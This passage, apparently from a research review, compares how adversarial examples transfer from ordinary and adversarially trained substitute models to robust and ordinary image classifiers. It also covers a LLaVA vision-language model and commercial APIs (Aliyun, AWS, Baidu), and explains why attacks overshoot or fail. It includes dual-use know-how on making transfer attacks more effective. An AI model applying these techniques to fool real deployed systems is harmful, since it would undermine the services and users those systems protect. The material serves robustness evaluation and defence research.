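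Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, made a similar comparison on ImageNet with newer defences. They ran 13 attacks, four of which query the target, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They report eight defences in the abstract but give results for nine robust models. They counted an attack as successful only when it changed the model's answer, so ordinary mistakes did not inflate the success rates.

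To isolate the effect of the substitute's training, they used an ordinary and a robust version of the same network, WideResNet-101-2, as substitutes. The table compares the success rates of MI-FGSM, the plain momentum attack, with those of white-box AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network and Swin-L is a large vision transformer. The last target combines the outputs of a robust model and an ordinary one.

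| Target | From ordinary substitute | From robust substitute | White-box AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 51.62% | 15.96% | not reported |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.98% | 12.44% | 50.53% |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 0.60% | 9.67% | 25.95% |
| Swin-L, robust | 0.51% | 8.94% | 25.98% |
| Robust and ordinary combined | 2.00% | 7.59% | 25.48% |

The attack changed the answers of the robust single models less than 1% of the time when it used the ordinary substitute. Using the robust substitute raised this rate by a factor of 13 to 18. Across all the attacks and the four robust targets, robust substitutes raised the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points on average. They lowered it by an average of 35 points against the ordinary ResNet-50.

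AutoAttack fooled the combined model least often, but examples made on an ordinary substitute fooled it more often than any other robust target. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the combined model's ordinary member makes it vulnerable to these examples. Examples made on the robust substitute fooled it least often. A ranking by white-box accuracy can therefore mislead someone choosing between defences, and the right ranking depends partly on which substitute the attacker is likely to use.

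More elaborate attacks did little or no better than MI-FGSM. With the robust substitute, MI-FGSM fooled ConvNeXt-L 9.67% of the time. Random resizing raised the rate to 9.74% and variance tuning raised it to 9.71%, while the translation-invariant attack lowered it to 7.28%. These refinements often make a large difference against ordinary targets. Against a robust target, an attacker gains more from changing the substitute than from refining the attack.

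LGV was an exception in both studies. It gained very little from a robust substitute when the target was one of Djilani and colleagues' robust single models, but it remained strong against undefended targets. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, LGV on the most robust substitute lowered these targets' accuracy by 89.50 points, compared with 92.45 points on undefended substitutes. Both teams suspected that LGV's retraining destroys the substitute's robustness. Djilani and colleagues tested this by running AutoAttack on ten of the retrained copies, and every copy had 0% accuracy. Ten copies from GHOST, an attack that randomly rescales connections without retraining, had an average accuracy of 51.54%.

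Square, a score-based attack that changes random squares of the picture, fooled Swin-L only 8.65% of the time, even with up to 1,000 queries per picture. A single submission of the MI-FGSM example from the robust substitute did slightly better (8.94%). BASES, which uses the target's responses to adjust the weights of several substitutes, succeeded 1.26% of the time without robust models among its substitutes and 12.55% with them.

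### The much higher figures at 16/255

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) seems to contradict all this, since its robust targets were only 13.16% accurate under attack from robust substitutes. The researchers adversarially trained 36 network designs on ImageNet and obtained ordinary versions of the same designs. For the transfer test, they used four small designs as substitutes and eight large ones as targets, each in both versions.

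MIG, a momentum attack that uses integrated gradients instead of ordinary ones, generated the examples. It scales the image's brightness from black to full in 20 steps, averages the gradients over these steps, and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's value. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times that of the ImageNet studies above.

The paper's main comparison uses accuracy under attack. The clean accuracies of the same targets, averaged from its detailed results, allow a fairer one.

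| Substitute | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |

Robust substitutes still have a large advantage against robust targets after this correction. The researchers also stress that robust substitutes hurt robust targets even more than ordinary targets, but this conclusion looks weaker because both groups of targets lost about 51 points. Robust targets did lose a larger share of their correct answers, because they started with fewer.

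The targets were also not very robust. They were trained with a budget of only 2/255. In the paper's white-box tests, the eight robust targets averaged about 16% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and about 10% at 5/255. The examples transferred from robust substitutes at 16/255 therefore lowered accuracy about as much as a white-box attack with less than a third of that budget. These models had little protection at 16/255, whatever substitute the attacker used.

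The transfer gap between convolutional networks and transformers narrowed after adversarial training but did not disappear. Adversarial examples from a small robust transformer reduced a larger robust transformer's accuracy to 6.90%, but reduced the accuracy of the seven robust convolutional targets only to between 15% and 28%. Examples from the three robust convolutional substitutes reduced the convolutional targets' accuracy to 9.02% on average.

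### What a large budget measures

Wang and colleagues call for tests against stronger defences, but their untargeted tests, like many others, use a budget of 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* cautions that this setting overstates transfer, because a perturbation this large may cause errors even in models that share no particular weakness.

Its researchers tested this on four ordinary ImageNet classifiers. At 16/255, plain PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the three other designs 6.2% of the time on average. When they ran the same attack on a robust Swin-B, its examples fooled the four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time. OPS on the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 71.9%, but stricter tests greatly reduced that figure:

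| Attack goal | Budget | OPS success on the three other designs |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 16/255 | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label | 4/255 | 14.3% |
| A chosen wrong label | 16/255 | 11.7% |
| A chosen wrong label | 4/255 | 0.3% |

The drop shows that a rate measured at 16/255 cannot predict the rate at 4/255. It is weaker evidence that the high rates come from general damage to the picture, because both PGD attacks had the same budget and the one on the ordinary ResNet-50 rarely worked. Perturbation size alone therefore cannot explain the 78.5%. A robust model responds mainly to broader patterns, such as an animal's head or legs, and a perturbation made on it probably changes those patterns. The changes can only be slight at 4/255, but at 16/255 they may be large enough to mislead almost any classifier.

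That could be a shared weakness or a damaged picture, depending on how the altered picture looks to a person. A test with random noise of the same size, or with human viewers, would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports neither for its classifiers.

The budget also helps explain why robust substitutes did slightly better than ordinary ones against ordinary targets in *Defense That Attacks*, but far worse in the two studies with smaller budgets. Broad patterns need large changes, while the fragile patterns that ordinary networks share need only small ones. The budget may not be the whole explanation, since the substitutes in *Defense That Attacks* were also much less robust than those in the other two studies.

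A model is robust only relative to a given perturbation budget. Under white-box PGD, the four robust classifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* misclassified 14.2% to 42.0% of images at a budget of 4/255 and 63.0% to 95.2% at 16/255.

### Transfer between robust classifiers at 4/255

The same paper's main tests use a budget of 4/255 and 500 clean images that every compared model labels correctly. PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 0.4% of the time. Six attacks designed for transfer succeeded between 0.6% and 2.2% of the time, so sharing a design barely helped the attacker. PGD examples from the robust model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

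The researchers then tried PGD between four robust classifiers of different designs. The values on the diagonal are white-box results.

| Substitute | Against ResNet-50 | Against ConvNeXt-B | Against ViT-B | Against Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% (white-box) | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% (white-box) | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% (white-box) | 5.4% |
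| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% (white-box) |

Eleven of the twelve transfer rates are below 10%, and the average is 5.8%. OPS averaged 5.9%, which again suggests that refining the attack does little to increase transfer when both models are robust.

A low rate can mean that the models have little in common, or that the target is hard to fool by any method. To tell these apart, the researchers divide one rate by the other:

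normalised success rate = transfer success rate ÷ white-box success rate on the same target

The normalised rate from the robust ResNet-50 is 8.4/42.0, or 20%, to ViT-B and 1.4/14.2, or about 10%, to ConvNeXt-B. The average over the twelve pairs is about 18%, compared with 1.2% from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the robust one. By this measure, the robust models share weaknesses, although most of a white-box attack's success does not transfer.

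The normalised rate can mislead because its denominator, the white-box rate on the target, depends on the attack. From ConvNeXt-B to ResNet-50, PGD had a transfer rate of 6.8% and a white-box rate of 32.2%, which gives a normalised rate of 21%. OPS transferred only slightly better on the same pair (8.8%), but its white-box rate was just 13.4%, which gives 66%. The higher normalised rate comes from OPS being a poor white-box attack on robust models.

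Even PGD may be too weak a reference. Djilani and colleagues found that AutoAttack succeeded 28.0% of the time against a robust ConvNeXt-B from the same developers, about twice PGD's rate. Part of that gap may arise because the filter on clean pictures favours easy ones. Using a stronger white-box attack as the reference would raise the denominator and lower the normalised rates.

The budget still affects transfer after normalising. At 16/255, the average PGD transfer rate between the four robust classifiers was 37.2%, and the normalised average was about 43%. With a larger budget, the attacker did more damage overall and recovered a larger fraction of the white-box damage.

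### Maps of the sensitive pixels

To explain these results, the researchers compared which parts of a picture each classifier is sensitive to. They drew maps like those for purifiers, but based on the input gradient. Each colour value gets +1 or −1 to match the sign of its gradient, or 0 if the gradient's size is at most 0.00001. They measured the similarity of two models as the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 pictures.

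Suppose a picture has four colour values. One model's gradients are (0.00003, −0.00002, 0.000004, 0), so its map is (+1, −1, 0, 0). Another model's map is (+1, 0, 0, −1). Each map marks two sensitive values and they agree on one, so their cosine is 1/(√2 · √2) = 0.5. If the second map's first value were −1, the cosine would be −0.5. The maps therefore record which colour values are sensitive and the direction in which changing each one raises the loss.

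The similarity was close to zero between two ordinary classifiers and between an ordinary and a robust one, but it was always positive between robust classifiers, even across designs. The robust models' maps concentrated on the object in the picture, while the ordinary models' maps looked like scattered noise. This could also explain why transfer was stronger from robust to ordinary models than in the other direction. Changes to a few important regions can mislead both kinds of model, but much of the scattered noise that fools an ordinary model has little effect on a robust one.

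The fixed threshold is a weakness of the method. A very confident classifier has a small loss gradient everywhere, because the factor p − y is nearly zero. Many of its gradient values then fall below the threshold regardless of where the classifier is sensitive, and a blank map counts as a similarity of zero. Djilani and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the cosine between full gradients on 1,000 images, which does not depend on the gradients' size. They also found that robust targets aligned better with robust substitutes than with ordinary ones, even when the substitutes had very different designs. The two methods agree despite having different flaws, and both results fit the first-order account of transfer.

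### Models that answer questions about pictures

The researchers repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model. Its visual encoder turns a picture into numbers, a projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model answers a question about the picture. They kept the projector and language model fixed and swapped the encoder, using the ordinary CLIP model and three robust encoders (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP).

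The attack ran 100 steps of PGD through the whole system, with a budget of 4/255, to make the correct answer less likely without changing the question. The table shows how often the answer became wrong on questions that all the systems had answered correctly.

| Encoder used for the attack | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ordinary) | 35.0% (white-box) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
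| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% (white-box) | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% (white-box) | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% (white-box) |

The robust encoders show the same pattern as the classifiers, but they have much more in common with each other. Attacks transferred between FARE and SimCLIP, in both directions, at 86% to 91% of the white-box rate. This is close to a best case for the attacker, because both are adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP and all three robust encoders have the same design. The attacker also has the real projector and language model, so the test covers only one component, the encoder, just as the test of purifiers that shared a ResNet-50 covered only the purifier.

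With a perturbation budget of 16/255, examples made with the ordinary CLIP encoder still changed the robust systems' answers less than 1% of the time. Examples made with one robust encoder succeeded against another 23% to 35% of the time. This is further evidence that breaking a robust system depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its size.

### One scale for the four studies

The results agree much better when all are expressed as the share of correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. The table's figures for Fenaux and colleagues and *Defense That Attacks* are the accuracy points lost divided by clean accuracy. The other two studies already exclude mistakes that the model makes without an attack. All the targets are robust or are treated as robust in their study.

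| Study and attack | Budget | From ordinary substitutes | From robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ImageNet, PGD | 4/255 | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet, VNI-FGSM | 4/255 | 1.3% | 9.6% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, VNI-FGSM | 4/255 | 2.3% | 11.3% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM | 8/255 | 3.9% | 19.6% |
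| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet, VNI-FGSM | 16/255 | 9.1% | not tested |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ImageNet, PGD | 16/255 | not reported | 37.2% |
| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet, MIG | 16/255 | 25% | 80% |

The three ImageNet measurements at 4/255 are close, given that the teams chose different targets and substitutes. Two of the teams used the same attack and got 9.6% and 11.3% from robust substitutes. The results still disagree at 16/255, where the targets in *Defense That Attacks* did far worse than those in the other studies. That paper used a different attack and different targets, which had already lost about three quarters of their correct answers under white-box PGD at 4/255.

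Robust models give substantial protection against transfer at the perturbation budgets for which RobustBench ranks them. On ImageNet, a single adversarial example per image from a well-chosen robust substitute makes a robust model misclassify roughly one in ten of the images it would otherwise get right. For an ordinary model facing the best attack from an ordinary substitute, the figure is about six in ten. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, the best attack left defended ImageNet models with an average accuracy of 63.5% and undefended ones with 28.9%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 70.5% and 1.6%. The defended models were less accurate on clean images, by about 4 points on ImageNet and 6 on CIFAR-10, but this loss is small by comparison for anyone who expects to be attacked.

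The one-in-ten figure is an average for attacks on a single robust substitute, and a determined attacker could probably do better. Attacking several different ordinary networks at once greatly improves transfer to other ordinary networks, but none of the four studies tried this with several different robust networks without querying the target. BASES combined robust substitutes but also queried the target, and it fooled the strongest ImageNet defences about 12% of the time.

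## Why a slightly robust substitute transfers so well

Most of the robust substitutes in the previous section were published defences, and at small perturbation budgets their adversarial examples rarely fooled ordinary targets. But a substitute trained to withstand much smaller changes produces examples that fool ordinary models more often than those from an ordinary substitute do.

### The best training budget

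Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon studied this effect in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), mainly for targeted attacks. They trained ten ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, one normally and nine adversarially, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Most of these budgets are tiny. An ℓ2 change of 0.1, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values, moves each value by less than 0.1 on the 0–255 scale. The attacks were far larger, usually with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to about 24.

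The attack used 1,000 images, one from each class, and each was assigned a different wrong label as its target. It ran for 300 steps with momentum, random resizing and gradient blurring, and directly raised the target class's score. The table gives targeted success rates. CLIP, used here as a classifier, was trained to match images with captions rather than to predict ImageNet labels.

| Target | Ordinary substitute | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
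|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional networks (average) | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Targeted attacks on every convolutional model succeeded most often when the substitute was trained with a perturbation budget of about 0.1, and success kept falling as the budget rose beyond 1. The best budget was higher for attacks on transformers. Slightly robust substitutes also improved untargeted attacks.

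The peak depends on the attack as well as the target. When the attack used the ordinary classification loss instead of the class score, average success against the eight convolutional networks was 12.8% with the ordinary substitute, 53.5% with one trained at a budget of 0.1, and 61.2% with one trained at a budget of 1. A likely reason is that the gradient of this loss contains the factor p − y, which shrinks towards zero once the substitute is confident in the chosen label. A more robust substitute becomes confident more slowly, so the attack can make progress for longer.

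### Defended targets

Springer and colleagues also attacked five networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Examples from the ordinary substitute did not transfer to them. Targeted success rose substantially with the substitute's robustness, and the researchers report no decline like the one for ordinary targets. The attacks could be up to about twelve times the targets' training budget, so the results don't show how well attacks within that budget transfer.

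Fenaux and colleagues found no clear correlation between robustness and transfer among published CIFAR-10 defences, but those models differed in design and training method. Springer and colleagues kept the design fixed and varied only the training budget, which isolates the effect of robustness much better.

### Small patterns inside larger ones

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, offers an explanation. In its account, small, fragile patterns are part of broad ones, as the texture of a dog's nose is part of its head.

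A classifier can recognise a dog without using every small pattern in the image. One network might rely on the texture of the nose and another on the fur around the ears, so an attack that alters only the nose would fool only the first. If slight adversarial training makes a network use more of the patterns that other networks also use, an attack on it should transfer more widely.

To check that fragile patterns belong to broad ones, the researchers combined the two procedures from Ilyas and colleagues described earlier. They trained a network on adversarially altered pictures with random labels, so that the patterns that predicted the label were mostly fragile ones. They then tested the network on pictures rebuilt from the features of a robust network. If the two kinds of pattern were unrelated, accuracy should have been close to chance.

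On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, accuracy was 21% to 23% for pictures rebuilt from networks with training budgets between 1/16 and 1. The stricter "next class" labels make broad patterns misleading. With these labels, accuracy was only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, which is weak evidence, but 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, about twice the chance rate.

The researchers showed the rise and fall more directly by testing an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt from the features of other ResNet-50s. Its accuracy was 58.3% when the features came from an ordinary network, 83.7% when they came from a network with a training budget of 1/32, and 56.3% when the budget was 1. The features of a slightly robust network were therefore more useful to the ordinary classifier than those of another ordinary network.

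Part of the rise may simply come from the rebuilding process, which starts from an unrelated picture. Small changes to a picture are enough to change an ordinary network's activations, so the rebuilt image still looks much like the starting picture, which may mislead the classifier. This cannot explain why accuracy fell again at higher training budgets.

### Copying features from one picture to another

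Springer and colleagues also tested how well individual features transfer on ImageNet. They chose ten pictures as targets and altered 990 others, within a budget of 16/255, so that the substitute's last internal layer responded to each as it did to one of the targets. They then showed each altered picture and its target to a different network and measured the cosine between that network's responses to the two. A high cosine means that the attack changed features that both networks use. The column headings give the substitute's training budget.

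| Target | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 v2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.482 | 0.437 | 0.271 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

These results have no baseline for unaltered pictures, so CLIP's high values do not show that it shares more features with the substitute than ViT does. Within each row, the cosine rises and then falls, and its peaks roughly match those for attack success. On CIFAR-10 the pattern was the same but weaker.

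Springer and colleagues suggest that a strongly robust network ignores many of the fragile patterns that ordinary targets rely on, so an attack on it leaves those patterns unchanged. The broad patterns it does rely on also matter to ordinary targets, but changing them enough to switch a label uses more of the perturbation budget.

An invented example shows how this could produce both results. Suppose a network's gradient has three perpendicular parts: one for patterns that only this network uses, one for small shared patterns and one for broad shared patterns. Their lengths are (2, 2, 0.5) in an ordinary network, (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) in a slightly robust one and (0.2, 0.2, 0.5) in a strongly robust one. The private parts of any two networks are also perpendicular. The gradient alignments are then:

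| Substitute | With an ordinary target | With a strongly robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Slightly robust | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Strongly robust | 0.39 | 0.88 |

Making the substitute slightly robust removes most of the private part, which improves transfer to both targets. Making it strongly robust also removes most of the small shared patterns, which reduces transfer to the ordinary target but improves transfer to the robust one. Under the first-order formula, transfer to each target should rise and fall with the values in that target's column.

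### A trade-off between smoothness and alignment

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise differently. It argues that adversarial training smooths the substitute's loss, which helps transfer, but also makes the substitute's gradients less like the target's, which hurts transfer.

They measure smoothness by the curvature of the loss:

σ = E[ largest eigenvalue of ∇ₓ²L(x, y) ]

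∇ₓ²L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. A model with a lower σ is smoother, so its gradient stays useful over a longer distance. Gradient similarity is the same cosine as gradient alignment. An example counts as transferring if both models label the clean picture correctly and the altered one incorrectly.

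Their proof gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer from a substitute F to a target G:

P(transfer) ≥ 1 − α − γ_F − γ_G − [ ε(1 + α) − (1 − α)(c_F − ε√(2 − 2S)) ] / (ε − c_G)

Here ε is the attack's ℓ2 budget, α is an upper limit on how often the attack fails on the substitute, γ_F and γ_G are the two models' error rates on clean pictures, and S is the lowest alignment on any picture. The remaining terms are distances along each model's gradient:

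c_F = min over pictures of [ m_F − L_F(x, y) − σ̄_F ε²/2 ] / ‖∇ₓL_F(x, y)‖

c_G = max over pictures of [ m_G − L_G(x, y) + σ̄_G ε²/2 ] / ‖∇ₓL_G(x, y)‖

For each model, m is the smallest loss of any wrong label on the altered picture, and σ̄ is the highest curvature on any picture. An example that fools the substitute must have moved at least c_F along the substitute's gradient, and a move of c_G along the target's gradient is enough to fool the target. A smoother substitute has a lower σ̄_F and hence a higher c_F, which raises the bound, as does higher alignment.

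If the attack always fools the substitute and neither model makes mistakes on clean pictures, the bound simplifies to

P(transfer) ≥ ( c_F − c_G − ε√(2 − 2S) ) / ( ε − c_G )

With invented values of ε = 1, c_F = 0.9 and c_G = 0.2, an alignment of 0.98 guarantees transfer at least 62.5% of the time. An alignment of 0.5 gives a negative bound, which guarantees nothing. Since c_F cannot exceed ε, the bound is useful only if S is above 0.5, unless c_G is negative. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16, and S is the minimum, so it can be no higher. The theorem therefore suggests which properties might help, but it does not predict transfer between real networks like these.

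Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss within the training budget, which is the clean loss plus the largest possible rise. If the clean picture is at a local minimum of the loss, that rise is about half the curvature times the squared budget, so training to reduce it also reduces the curvature and makes the loss smoother.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the substitute's curvature dropped steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while its alignment with ordinary targets declined gradually. Zhang, Hu and colleagues infer that smoothing at first helps transfer more than the loss of alignment hurts it, but no longer does once little curvature remains. They suggest that alignment declines because adversarial examples differ from natural pictures, so the substitute effectively learns from different data than the target.

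### Smoothing a substitute by other means

If different training data reduces alignment, other changes to the data should do the same. The researchers tried mixing two images and their labels (mixup), pasting part of one image into another (cutmix), blanking out regions (cutout) and making labels less certain (label smoothing). On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 4/255, even the mildest version of each lowered average untargeted success from 55.2% to between 29.7% and 52.6%. Label smoothing made the substitute smoother, but it reduced alignment so much that transfer still became worse.

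They also tried training penalties that leave the data unchanged. One penalises the length of the loss gradient with respect to the picture, and another how quickly the class scores change with the picture. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains the network to keep its loss low even when its parameters shift slightly. The table gives untargeted success at 4/255, averaged over four targets, and alignment with an ordinary VGG-16.

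| Training of the substitute | Alignment, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 55.2% | 11.3% |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.139 | 57.0% | 16.6% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 59.5% | 22.7% |
| Class-score penalty | 0.185 | 74.2% | 26.5% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 75.9% | 19.5% |
| SAM and class-score penalty | 0.219 | 81.0% | 33.0% |

The two input penalties smoothed the substitute much more than SAM did, but attacks from the SAM substitute transferred better on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNette. Smoothness alone therefore does not determine which substitute is best, contrary to Demontis and colleagues' advice to choose a strongly regularized one. Combining SAM with a penalty on class scores worked better than either alone on both datasets.

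Across all the training methods, smoothness and alignment together explained 69% to 92% of the variation in untargeted success, depending on the target and attack budget. On CIFAR-10, alignment mattered less and smoothness more as the attack budget grew. With a ResNet-50 target, for example, alignment's correlation with success fell from 0.91 at 4/255 to about 0.76 at 16/255, while smoothness's rose from 0.54 to about 0.75. This makes sense because a larger attack moves the input farther from the point where the gradients were compared.

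Attack success against commercial services also rose and then fell as the substitute's training budget increased. With ImageNette substitutes and an attack budget of 16/255, untargeted attacks on Aliyun succeeded 52.2% of the time with an ordinary substitute, 82.6% with an ℓ2 training budget of 1 and 60.0% with a budget of 5. The rates were 13.4%, 24.0% and 16.0% for AWS, and 53.8%, 60.4% and 53.4% for Baidu. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used Mao and colleagues' code for these tests but found a clearer effect of adversarial training than the earlier study had.

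### Does slight robustness make models more alike?

The two accounts make different predictions about how similar a slightly robust substitute is to an ordinary target. If the substitute gains by using more shared patterns, its similarity to the target should rise before it falls. If it gains only by becoming smoother, its similarity should not rise.

Each team's measurements support its own account. The cosine between feature responses for ResNet-50 v2 rose from 0.284 to 0.497 at a training budget of 0.1. The gradient alignment between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 fell from 0.141 to 0.139 at a budget of 0.01, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that it fell further at larger budgets.

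The two groups measured different things. Springer and colleagues compared feature responses after a long attack with a budget of 16/255. Their test does not rule out the smoothness account, because a smoother substitute could produce perturbations that carry over better to the target's features even if the two networks shared no more features than before. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared gradients on clean images, and alignment there can fail to reflect what happens later in an attack, as *The Scissors Effect* found for random resizing.

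The success of the loss-gradient penalty does not settle the matter either. It smooths the substitute without adversarial examples, which seems to favour the smoothness account. But for a small ℓ2 training budget ε, the worst-case loss is approximately

L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖

so penalising the gradient's length is nearly the same as mild adversarial training. It would also discourage a network from relying on fragile patterns. SAM's results are more useful here, because it acts on the parameters and still raised both alignment and transfer. They show that better alignment can accompany better transfer, but not that slight adversarial training works in the same way.

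The explanations based on smoothing and on shared patterns agree about defended targets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that mild adversarial training raised a substitute's alignment with an adversarially trained VGG-16 from 0.131 to 0.178. Smoothing and shared patterns may both contribute to transfer, but the evidence does not show how much each matters.

More recent papers use the effect but don't settle its cause. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) treats slightly robust substitutes as an established tool for targeted attacks. A standard targeted attack on a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of only 0.01 fooled the transformer Swin 23.2% of the time, and the paper's new method raised this to 41.6%. *Defense That Attacks* compares ordinary substitutes with robust ones trained at a single budget, so it cannot show whether transfer rises and then falls as the budget grows. A more direct test would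 be to train substitutes at several small budgets and measure their alignment with the target at every step of the attack. If alignment were already higher at the start, smoothness alone could not explain the gain.

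## When a stronger attack restores the right answer

A larger perturbation budget allows every change that a smaller one allows, so it cannot make a model harder to fool. Extra steps cannot either, as long as the attacker keeps the best image found so far. Yet in some published tests, a model's accuracy rises as the attack's steps or budget increase. Such a rise points to a flaw in the attack, which may or may not be related to the defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the attack's success rate and loss against the number of steps.

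### Stepping out of a thin wrong region

In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) trained networks with a penalty that confines a layer's activations to a few dimensions, without adversarial training. An attack that stopped as soon as the label changed fooled these networks more often, and with less distortion, than an attack that ran for a fixed number of steps.

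To find out why, they measured two kinds of accuracy after each step k. If y(x, k) is the network's label for image x after k steps, then:

instantaneous accuracy = share of images with y(x, k) = y(x, 0)

cumulative accuracy = share of images with y(x, j) = y(x, 0) for every j from 1 to k

Instantaneous and cumulative accuracy both use the network's own label for the clean image as the reference, even when that label is wrong. Suppose an attack runs for three steps on four images. The first image's label differs from the reference after steps 1 and 2, the second's only after step 2, the third's only after step 3, and the fourth's never. Instantaneous accuracy is then 75%, 50% and 75% after the three steps, while cumulative accuracy is 75%, 50% and 25%.

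Sanyal and colleagues ran two iterative attacks, apparently white-box, on one of their networks. The attacks had a budget of 0.1 of the brightness range (about 26/255) and took steps of 0.01. Instantaneous accuracy sometimes rose from one step to the next, and it levelled off far above cumulative accuracy. Many images had therefore been misclassified at an earlier step and then regained their original label.

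A narrow region of wrong labels can produce this pattern. Suppose a classifier is wrong only between 2.7 and 3.7 units from the image along the attack's path, and the loss peaks at 3.4. An attack with steps of 1 enters this region on its third step. The loss is still rising at 3, so the fourth step goes to 4, where the classifier is right. Past the peak, the loss increases back towards the image, so the attack returns to 3 and keeps alternating between 3 and 4. It therefore succeeds if stopped after nine steps but fails if stopped after ten. With steps of 2, the attack alternates between 2 and 4 and never lands in the region.

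One of the two attacks may also change direction because it targets the least likely class, which Sanyal and colleagues select again at every step. The attack may therefore switch targets just as the current one becomes likely.

A single large step can also jump over a region that the model misclassifies, even if the model has no defence. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception-v3 with one step towards the least likely class. Its accuracy fell from 30.8% with a budget of 2/255 to 27.2% with 4/255 and 8/255, then rose to 29.5% with 16/255. A deeper version of the network showed the same small rise.

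### Keeping the best image

The remedy is to save the most successful image along the attack's path. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. They call this a silent success and fix it by wrapping the attack in code that tracks the best result.

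"Best" needs a careful definition, because the image with the highest loss may have the right label. Suppose a picture of a cat has probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.05 for fox after one step, and 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 after the next. The usual loss rises from 0.80 to 1.02, but the label changes from "dog" back to "cat". The margin loss that Carlini and Wagner use avoids this problem:

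margin loss = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

The margin loss is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. In the example, it falls from about +0.11 to −0.12, so an attack that keeps the image with the highest margin loss would keep the successful one.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also address the overshooting. Their version of PGD, a component of AutoAttack, starts with a step of twice the budget. At set points, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then returns to the best image so far. In the thin-region example, it could go back to 3 and try a step of 0.5, which stays inside the region at 3.5. With the usual loss, this attack beat the best of six ordinary PGD settings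 on 32 of 43 defended models. It was worse mainly on models with gradient masking, where the largest fixed step worked best.

### Perturbations that reveal the correct label

Kurakin and colleagues found a larger and stranger effect on ImageNet. They trained one Inception-v3 on FGSM examples and another on examples made with a single step towards the least likely class, then attacked each network with the method used in its training. The table shows each network's accuracy.

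| Method used for training and attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

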